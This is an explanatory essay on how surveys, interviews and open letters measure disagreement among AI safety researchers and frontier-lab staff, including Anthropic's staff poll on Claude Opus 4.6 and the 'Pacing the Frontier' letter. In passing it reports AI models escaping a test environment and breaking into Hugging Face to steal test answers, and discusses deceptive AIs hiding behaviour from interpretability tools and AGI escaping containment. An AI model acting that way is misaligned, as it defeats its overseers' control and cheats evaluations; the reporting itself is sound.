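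That last figure is consistent with attendees still worrying about misaligned AI, since someone can think it the greatest danger and still want the next million dollars to go to something more neglected. The question was also ambiguous. Anyone who assumed a fixed budget had to reduce work on something, while others may have voted to expand everything. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

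Attendees could also pick up to three of 14 sub-fields as most in need of significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US–China relations were the most popular. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of beliefs. According to the critic, prominent members of that circle had written memos promoting work on AI-enabled takeover, the organisers had put the memos on the reading list, and the poll then showed that "leaders" agreed. The critic guessed that the circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the summit selected people who care about existential risk, but replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered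 the poll before reading them.

Another commenter named five groups that the summit might have missed: people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old and very pessimistic safety organisation; campaigners for a pause; academic machine-learning researchers; people who study interactions among many AIs and institutions; and people around Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented.

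The objection counts most against the result on AI-enabled takeover, which the invitations and the reading list could both have raised. It is a much weaker objection to the finding that attendees disagree about risk, because if the organisers invited people for their shared beliefs, safety specialists as a whole probably disagree even more.

### Fifteen controversial statements

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) is a research group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. In 2026 it privately polled a panel of 14 researchers on 14 statements about controversial questions in alignment. The panel included the blogger Scott Alexander, staff of NVIDIA and Amazon, and several specialists in animal welfare. CaML then posted those statements and one more on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers cast 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement.

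Each vote was a number from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). The "lean" is the average vote, and the standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the votes spread around it. A lean of 0 could mean that everyone voted 0 (an SD of 0) or that half voted −5 and half voted +5 (an SD of 5, the highest possible). Votes spread evenly over the eleven whole numbers would have an SD of about 3.2.

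| Statement, in brief | Forum readers | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion should be one of the traits that alignment promotes | 89% agreed (lean +2.4, SD 1.9) | Not asked |
| Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools | 84% agreed | Lean +0.4, SD 2.6 |
| Work on s-risks is on track | Lean −2.0; 3 of 73 agreed | Disagreed |
| Extra work on s-risks is worth more than extra work on existential risk | Lean −1.2 | Lean +1.2, SD 3.2 |
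| The AI safety community neglects non-human suffering | SD 3.1, in two camps | Members on both sides |

(S-risks are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Interpretability tools let researchers look inside a model to see how it works.)

Compassion was the most popular idea in the polls. It was also one of the easiest to support, because nobody had to say what a developer should give up for it. One of the few dissenters called it "a bit ill defined" and said some versions are much more paternalistic than others.

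The readers disagreed most about animals. CaML noticed that some of them were answering different questions. Those who agreed tended to mean that the field neglects animals relative to how much they suffer, while those who disagreed meant that it pays animals more attention than most people do. Both claims could be true, but the readers also had different values about how much animal suffering should count in decisions about AI.

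The panel and the readers leaned in opposite directions on s-risks, but expertise may not be the reason. CaML thinks its panel is probably more interested in s-risks and animals than alignment researchers generally are. The panel was also so small that one member switching from +5 to −5 would have lowered its average by 0.7. Expertise may better explain the gap on interpretability, since panellists put many conditions in their comments. One, for example, thought deception would be hard to detect only if developers trained models in ways that rewarded hiding it.

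### What they got wrong about their colleagues

Alignment researchers in one survey misjudged several of their colleagues' opinions. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 researchers, nearly all recruited through LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Each person gave their own view of a statement, then said what they thought the community as a whole believed.

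Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They mostly rejected the idea that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, but thought the community accepted it. They were more hopeful about making progress before AGI than they thought others were. They also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much their colleagues valued high intelligence over traits such as work ethic and the ability to collaborate.

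Psychologists call this pattern pluralistic ignorance. It can make a group look more united than it is, because people who privately doubt the supposed consensus assume they are alone. Respondents complained in their comments that a few thought leaders had too much influence, which may explain some of the errors. On research, however, they correctly predicted that colleagues would be most enthusiastic about interpretability and testing models for dangerous abilities, and least enthusiastic about theory.

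Berg and colleagues also gave respondents a standard questionnaire about moral values. Alignment researchers scored high on compassion and low on respect for tradition, but their scores for liberty, which includes resistance to government control, were spread in roughly a bell curve. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and the liberty score was the most useful single input to a statistical model trained to predict who did. The group was young, mostly male and mostly left-leaning, with four self-described conservatives, and all of them were worried about AI. Even so, they seem to have disagreed about a pause partly because they valued freedom differently.

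*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, and describes more opposition to "standard views" than the interviewer expected. Seven interviewees accepted some version of the story in which misaligned AI seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Alex Turner, one of the two, argued that language models usually understand what people mean, unlike the literal-minded genies of older thought experiments. He thought AI might still take over because a human had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and of permanent, extreme inequality at around 5%. She therefore wanted powerful models to be open-source, which some other interviewees considered dangerous. Gillian Hadfield worried more that AI systems that don't follow social rules would destroy the trust on which banks and courts depend.

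Interviewees also differed over remedies. Seven stressed regulation and two were unenthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI down and one opposed that. Six favoured mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a neural network to find out how it works) and two were negative about it. These counts include only those who raised each subject, so the others didn't necessarily disagree. The sample included nobody from MIRI, although many interviewees criticised it.

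### How a close community comes to agree

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus society, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, and follows online forums about the future of AI. She chooses a career that addresses AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums.

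Ahmed and colleagues identify four activities that hold the community together: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. These reinforce each other. For example, a student might find an argument on a forum, be steered by a careers adviser towards work based on it, and win a prize for developing it. Money also helped, including grants from a fund set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt in 2022.

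Safety researchers' agreement that an AI catastrophe is possible is weak evidence that it is. Agreement supports a claim only to the extent that the group would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Hardly anyone spends a career on preventing AI catastrophe without first believing that one is possible, so safety researchers would agree on that whether or not it was true. This doesn't make their belief false, just as earthquakes matter even though most seismologists probably thought so before they entered the field.

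Shared reading weakens the evidence further. Suppose each person's estimate is the truth plus some error, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. An average of n such estimates is then only as reliable as an average of this many independent ones:

Effective number of estimates = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the summit's 59 estimates were uncorrelated, they would count as 59 independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.3, they would count as about 3.2, and inviting another 59 people from the same circles would raise that only to 3.3. Nobody has measured the correlation among safety researchers, but it is surely above zero.

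People may also be drawn to AI safety because they find a certain kind of argument persuasive. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that many communities refuse to base present decisions on long chains of hypotheticals. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe often rely on such chains, so those who join the field may be unusually comfortable with this kind of reasoning, whether or not they are better at judging it.

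Consensus in a selected group is more informative when it concerns something that didn't affect who joined, or when it goes against what members would like to believe. Alignment researchers told Berg and colleagues that their field was not on track to solve alignment. This reflects poorly on their own work, but it also supports the case for more funding.

Checks by outsiders would help even more, because they don't depend on who belongs to the group. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main result, although nine discussed their own limitations in some depth. The sample is very small and only one person assessed it, but finding no outside checks would be unlikely if more than about 28% of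 alignment papers cited them.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Many researchers who study AI's harms are among the least likely to attend a summit on existential risk. The field of AI ethics concentrates on harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, intrusive surveillance and badly paid data work. Its members often ask who holds power over AI and who suffers when it fails. Their disagreement with researchers focused on existential risk became more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Ethics researchers objected that the letter neglected existing harms in favour of speculative ones.

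Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how closely co-authorship connects AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They took 6,442 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to label papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of five or fewer co-authorship links connected a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

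The separation is real, but some of the figures make it look greater than it is. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. With shuffled labels, the share was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration reflects a few prolific authors who connect everybody. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.

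Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined whether papers in AI safety and AI ethics discuss the other field's ideas. They used a language model to help classify about 3,500 papers, and 95.4% were "disengaged" from the other field. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's whole approach, and 59 made a serious attempt to connect the two. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. Most of the disengagement is probably due to specialisation rather than hostility, since a paper on making image recognition robust to noise has no particular reason to discuss racial justice.

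According to Roytburg and Miller, two arguments keep AI ethics and AI safety apart. Ethics researchers argue that a focus on unlikely future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is harming now (the "distraction argument"). Safety researchers have replied that critics dismiss the danger without good arguments. Some also deny that safety is better funded, or that one field's gain must be the other's loss. Whether one field's gain is the other's loss depends largely on where funders would otherwise have put their money, which neither pair of researchers measured.

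By contrast, the "scoping argument" is that ethics researchers ask for things like justice and inclusion without telling engineers what to build. This is unfair to much of the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh show that ethics researchers have developed tests for bias, standard documentation for datasets and models, and a detailed mathematics of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Many would add that engineers can't fix every problem, and that some problems call for regulation or for giving the people affected a say.

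Some critics go further and attack the safety field's origins. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace it to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they connect to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts their account and argues that anti-Blackness is itself a catastrophe but that the field does not count it as one. Defenders of the field reply that these critics lump together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people calling for it believe.

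Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, think much of the dispute between safety and ethics researchers comes from a disagreement about facts. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, and ethics researchers consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. The fields also weigh harms differently. Safety research tends to be utilitarian and to count future generations, while ethics research gives extra weight to people who are already badly off.

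Bristow and colleagues also argue that there are many more than two positions. People disagree about open-source models, the power of AI companies and how soon AI will do most jobs, and a person's view on one of these doesn't reliably predict their views on the others. Belrose, who works on safety but fears inequality more than rogue AI, would be hard to place in either camp.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as good evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of real people are valuable, but those with technical backgrounds valued them less and collaborated less with other disciplines. An interview study of people harmed by a chatbot might therefore persuade one researcher but not another who wants benchmark results.

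The fields agree more when they discuss the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to record 1,254 stances towards particular risks and remedies in the papers that engaged with the other field, and only 1.4% were outright rejections. Researchers who discuss competition between AI developers in these papers largely agree that it undermines safety precautions. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

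## How do surveys and interviews measure disagreement inside AI companies?

The people who train and release frontier models are much harder to survey than people who publish papers. UCL could email almost 100,000 researchers because their names were on papers. AI companies don't publish lists of their staff, so an outsider can't draw a random sample of employees or calculate a response rate.

Staff who do receive a questionnaire have good reasons to ignore it. Their contracts bind them to confidentiality, and it isn't always obvious which opinions would reveal a company secret. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed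 three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which the researchers dispute, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. The dismissals probably made OpenAI staff more cautious about answering strangers' questions about safety.

Many employees also hold shares in their company. The Information reported that OpenAI has dropped a policy that made departing staff promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Even without such a rule, a survey that embarrassed a company could lower the value of its employees' shares, whether or not anyone found out who had answered.

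Small teams also make anonymity difficult. A safety team might have a dozen members, only one of whom joined in 2022. If a survey breaks down its results by employer, team and year of joining, that person's manager can identify their answers.

The people asking the questions can also face legal threats. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin that supports people who report dangers inside AI companies, ran a campaign asking the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

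### How a divided workforce can look united

Preference falsification means publicly expressing a view one doesn't hold, or hiding one's own, because of what honesty would cost. The cost may be a job, but it can also be something smaller, like a manager's good opinion or an invitation to the next important meeting. When dissenters keep quiet, a workforce looks more united than it is:

Visible dissent = actual dissent × share of dissenters who speak up

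Suppose 40% of the staff at one company think it should postpone a release, but only 25% of them say so. At a second company, 12.5% want to postpone, and 80% of them say so. Observers see 10% of staff objecting at each company, so the two look equally united, although the share of dissenters is more than three times as high at the first. Staff at the first company may also underestimate how many of their colleagues disagree, an example of the pluralistic ignorance that Berg and colleagues found among alignment researchers.

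Hidden opinions can also come out suddenly. Ten employees might all object to a release but stay silent because each is waiting for others to speak. The first will speak up once one other person has, the second once two others have, and so on up to the tenth. If a new colleague then objects without waiting for anyone, the first employee joins her, the second now has the two others he needed, and soon all eleven are objecting, although none of the original ten has changed their mind. For the same reason, a jump in signatures on open letters needn't mean that opinions have changed.

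Employees may hide doubts about AI risk as well as worries about it. If a company's leaders often talk about catastrophe, an employee who finds such talk silly may keep that to herself.

Some AI workers appear to hide their concerns, but there is no good measure of how many. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026, of which 16 were about AI safety. That is more than all the named cases AIWI had documented in nearly a decade. Some insiders evidently speak only anonymously, but AIWI chose the cases, so they can't be used to estimate what share of staff do this. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes doctoral research in which workplace culture kept engineers from acting on risks they recognised. The researchers plan to test this with a larger survey.

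*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. But the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns, so the 82% would include an engineer who didn't mention that a chatbot gets dates wrong. "AI workers" could also mean anyone from a researcher at Anthropic to a programmer at a firm that sells chatbots to other businesses. Unless we know who the respondents were and how the agency found them, we can't apply the figure to the frontier labs.

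A lot of disagreement probably stays inside the companies. *Call on AI companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that three quarters of the whistleblowers who received awards had first tried to deal with the problem internally. The companies therefore have records of dissent that outsiders don't. Even those records are probably incomplete. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. An employee who expected the lawyers to take the company's side might never have used those channels.

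### Talking to staff in private

Interviewers can get past some of this reluctance by promising not to name anyone. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) describes an early attempt, a report on AI and national security that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. The company interviewed more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person described what the report called a "lax approach to safety" at their lab, which did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab couldn't contain an AGI that tried to escape, even though the lab expected to build one soon. Many of those who shared concerns believed they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public.

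These interviews showed that some staff privately disagreed with how their employers were handling safety, but not how many. Many of the 200 people interviewed didn't work at a lab. Gladstone's chief executive also described the project as a "clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, so satisfied employees had less reason to get in touch.

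*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes its participants more clearly. The interviews were about using AI systems to develop better AI systems, which could speed up progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

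Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would worsen other dangers by speeding everything up. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Six worried about concentrated power. Only three raised the pressure on companies to put profit before safety, but the interviewers had no question about that on their list.

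They disagreed about how soon it would happen. One company scientist noted that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, and thought five more doublings might bring it to 40 hours. That would take 20 months, or until the first half of 2027. Others expected large obstacles. A PhD student thought language models at the time couldn't come up with ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will.

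Participants also split over regulatory "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Sceptics thought that a precise limit, such as a test score, would miss the real danger, and that a vague one would be impossible to enforce. One company scientist said verifying that everyone was complying would be "a nightmare". A former company scientist called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost everyone liked the idea of more transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research.

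Most of the quoted objections to red lines are about whether they would work, which is a question of fact. One company scientist came closer to disagreeing about values, arguing that a fixed limit might ban progress that turned out to be harmless. How much that matters depends on how much one values the progress. The interviewers didn't ask anyone how much progress they would give up for how much safety, so the study can't show whether supporters and opponents of red lines would make different trade-offs.

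### Company researchers and academics

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a company scientist who expected change to be gradual. All the participants at frontier companies said they and their colleagues regularly discussed automated AI research and were encouraged to. Academics had often given it little thought.

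Field and colleagues heard several explanations. One was that company staff had watched AI improve up close and had seen earlier sceptical predictions fail. Another was that researchers who already believed in rapid progress were more likely to leave academia for a lab. Some sceptics added that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors.

The gap may also look wider than it is because people hide their real views. One participant said that an academic who brought up these scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another, who worked at a company, thought such academics might lose funding. If academics hide their belief in rapid progress and company staff hide their doubts, the two groups' private views are closer than their public ones. Anonymous interviews should reduce this problem but can't remove it, because the interviewer still knows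 who is talking.

### How much 25 people can tell us

Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as a top risk. The 25 weren't a random sample of AI researchers, so their answers don't support the estimate a random sample would give, a true share of about 61% to 91%. Field and colleagues found seven by searching for papers on topics like "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, some of them on self-improving AI, and ten through professional contacts and the recommendations of earlier participants. People who have published on a danger, or who know others who "might have thought deeply about this", are more likely to consider it urgent. The 157 who didn't take part may have had less to say about it.

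The company sample is smaller still, at seven employees. If one in ten employees at the frontier companies held some unpopular view, a random sample of seven would have a 48% chance of including none of them (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The study therefore can't rule out sizeable minorities inside the companies. It also can't compare companies, because it protects participants' identities by describing each of them only as a research scientist at a "frontier AI company".

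Turning conversations into numbers also takes judgement. One person chose the themes, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the transcripts for some of the charts. According to the paper's summary, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more of the most capable systems for their own use. In the results, half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep such models internal. These claims differ slightly, but they give the reader quite different impressions.

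Interviews are best for learning why people hold their views, and none of this matters much for that purpose. If one scientist explains why red lines would fail, we can assess the argument without knowing how many colleagues agree.

### An anonymous survey of six companies

AIWI has tried to reach more people with an anonymous 2026 survey open to any employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Microsoft AI. The main part takes five minutes and an optional second part takes ten. It covers which concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns, and where staff can take them. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey.

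Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI needs some way of knowing that respondents really work at these companies. It uses four checks:

- It recruits people through particular routes, which give a first indication of who they are and where they work.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey.
- It asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer.
- It removes sets of answers that contradict each other in suspicious ways.

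Former employees or a determined impostor with a friend at the company might pass all four checks. The survey records no internet addresses and uses no cookies, which protects respondents but makes it harder to catch somebody answering twice. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" on its page, but its list of checks includes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. These may be different kinds of data, but a nervous employee would probably notice the discrepancy.

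AIWI promised to publish a report on its survey, but it did not appear to have released any results by early December 2026. Even a large number of responses would be hard to interpret, since people with a grievance are more likely to answer a whistleblowing group. AIWI also says it won't compare or rank companies, and employees don't have to say which one they work for. The survey could still show what keeps staff from raising concerns, but it isn't designed to find out whether they share the same values.

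### When a company polls its own staff

A company surveying its own staff has two big advantages over an outside surveyor. It knows who works there, and it can ask about secret projects. Anthropic used these advantages when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its safety framework required stronger safeguards once a model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a poll of 16 employees. It had also surveyed staff about the previous model, Opus 4.5.

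In the first answers, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, five of the 16 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could within three months with better tools around it. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one of the five as a "no", though that respondent had never directly answered the question.

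| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic had some reason to check, because several of the five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. But it followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. The follow-up would have missed any misreading among the other 11, so it could only reduce the number of people saying the model was close. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* adds that employees may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to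 think the pressure had been strong.

The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic would have reported the same reassuring result. thezvi similarly argued that even a 10% chance should have been enough to trigger the stronger safeguards.

The wording could also have influenced people's answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs into the decision, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The survey was also not anonymous, since Anthropic knew which five people to contact. In a comment that thezvi quoted, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, saw a clear potential for groupthink and social pressure.

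Even without pressure, staff may be poor judges of how much AI helps them. After running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR was sceptical that people can estimate such effects accurately. In Anthropic's poll, employees' estimates of how much more productive the model made them ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of these estimates were probably wrong, though the model may have helped one person more than 20 times as much as another.

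METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR relied largely on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody credibly reported the model automating a field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the terms of the review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing from the text.

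Anthropic's poll measured what staff thought the model could do, which is a judgement of fact. To learn about their values, Anthropic would have had to ask how much risk they were willing to accept and what they would give up to reduce it.

### What a sound survey would need

In a sound survey, each company would give its staff list to an independent body, such as a university, which would pick people at random and publish the response rate. The companies would have to promise in writing that answering breaks no contract, and give up any right to veto the results. To measure the difference between two companies to within ten percentage points, the survey would need about 190 replies from each, assuming that people who didn't reply held similar views to those who did.

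For the most sensitive questions, it could use a method called randomised response. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Have you hidden a safety concern from your manager?" If it lands heads she answers yes whatever the truth is, and if it lands tails she answers honestly. A yes then incriminates nobody, but the surveyor can still estimate the true share:

True share = 2 × (share answering yes) − 1

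If 60% answer yes, about 20% of staff have hidden a concern. But the coin adds noise, and at that level the survey would need about six times as many people to be as precise as one in which everybody answered directly and honestly. It would make sense to save the method for one or two questions.

The questions would also have to separate values from beliefs, which they could do by telling respondents what facts to assume: "Suppose a six-month delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, and all your company's rivals would also wait. Would you support it?" The survey could then ask again with the rivals carrying on, and again with the respondent's own shares losing a fifth of their value. A yes to the first version and a no to the third would give some evidence of how willing the respondent is to bear a financial loss. Asking people to guess their coworkers' answers, as Berg and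 colleagues did with alignment researchers, would help show whether staff misjudge one another's views.

Such a survey would need separate results for safety staff, for the researchers and engineers who make models more capable, and for everyone else, because a company-wide average could hide a sharp split between these groups. It still wouldn't work for the executives who decide when to release a model, because there are too few of them to keep anonymous and they have the most to lose from an honest answer.

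## What do open letters by company staff show about agreement?

Open letters avoid some of the problems of surveying AI companies. Outsiders can count the signatures without a staff list or a company's permission, and can read exactly what people signed. But a letter shows only who was willing to sign. Outsiders can't tell whether someone who didn't sign disagreed with it, feared for their job or never saw it.

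The broadest recent example is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller developers published on 28 July. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

### What the signatories asked for

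The statement's signatories think AI could make the future far better, but they warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They think the world "may need the option to buy time". They add that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole field. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those technical and political tools.

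The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now, propose a speed limit, name the danger signs that should trigger one, or offer to delay anything themselves. Some news reports obscured this. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". According to Nolan, the labs want neutral, government-backed rules for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to it at the same time.

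The letter had 1,134 signatures on launch day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 came from smaller developers, such as Thinking Machines and Mistral, and from Microsoft and Amazon. Of the total, 267 people signed anonymously, giving only their employer.

The named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, signed later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought xAI was the only conspicuous absence (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

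OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI did so cautiously, saying that the world will need to pace AI if development accelerates enough "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

An OpenAI employee who signed was agreeing with a text that OpenAI had helped to write, so signing showed little dissent from the company. Some employees may not have known this when they signed. Almost a quarter of all signatories still chose to be anonymous, perhaps because they feared their managers or just did not want to argue with strangers online.

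Signing was more awkward at Meta than at companies that endorsed the statement. On the day the signature of Meta's chief scientist became public, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A Meta employee's signature is therefore better evidence of conviction than one from those companies, although only 62 people at Meta signed.

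Even the two companies that endorsed it disagreed about a closely related policy. A few days earlier, Microsoft had organised a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that signed it, including OpenAI, which joined late. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position stressing the danger of misuse. A company could consistently support both letters, but widespread release of the most capable models would make a later slowdown harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

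### From signatures to support

Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, estimated the share of each company's staff who had signed. Using employee counts from LinkedIn, he got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. His signature counts were slightly higher than the launch-day counts above, which give almost the same shares.

The staff numbers are a bigger problem. LinkedIn counts include people who have left a company without updating their profile and miss people who have no profile. Trask's figure for Google is the least reliable, because he counted signatories from anywhere in Google, including one who worked on security for its cloud business, but divided by about 10,200 people, roughly the size of DeepMind. The result is too high for DeepMind and far too high for Google as a whole.

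All three companies also employ recruiters, salespeople and lawyers, some of whom signed, so the share of researchers who signed could be very different from the share of all staff. Mowshowitz suspected that the organisers had concentrated on senior people, because far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed.

Even an accurate signature rate would not tell us how many employees support a letter. If supporters are as likely as anyone else to see it, then:

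Share who signed = share who support it × share who saw it × share of supporters who signed after seeing it

Suppose 40% of Anthropic's staff saw the statement before its launch, and half of the supporters among them signed. A signature rate of 9.8% would then imply that 49% of staff supported it (0.098 ÷ 0.4 ÷ 0.5). Under the same assumptions, OpenAI's 3.3% would imply about 17% support.

The statement may have circulated less widely at OpenAI than at Anthropic. If only 20% of OpenAI's staff saw it, and half of the supporters among them signed, the same 3.3% would imply 33% support. If only a quarter of those supporters signed, support would be 66%, higher than at Anthropic. The difference in signature rates could therefore reflect differences in opinion, in how widely the statement circulated, or in how willing supporters were to sign.

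*Pacing the Frontier* gained few signatures after launch, which suggests that lack of awareness wasn't the main reason staff hadn't signed. thezvi counted 1,224 signatures a day after launch, Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August, and a later copy of the letter has 1,386, 22% more than at launch. By then the news coverage must have reached nearly everyone at these companies. If only 40% of staff had known about the letter at launch, and supporters had kept signing at the same rate as everyone else heard about it, the total should have grown by 150%.

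One explanation is that most employees had seen the statement before it was published. In that case the 49% is much too high, and Anthropic's true figure would be closer to 20%. Another is that people who heard about it late saw little point in signing after about 1,200 others had. Nobody has asked the non-signatories why they didn't sign.

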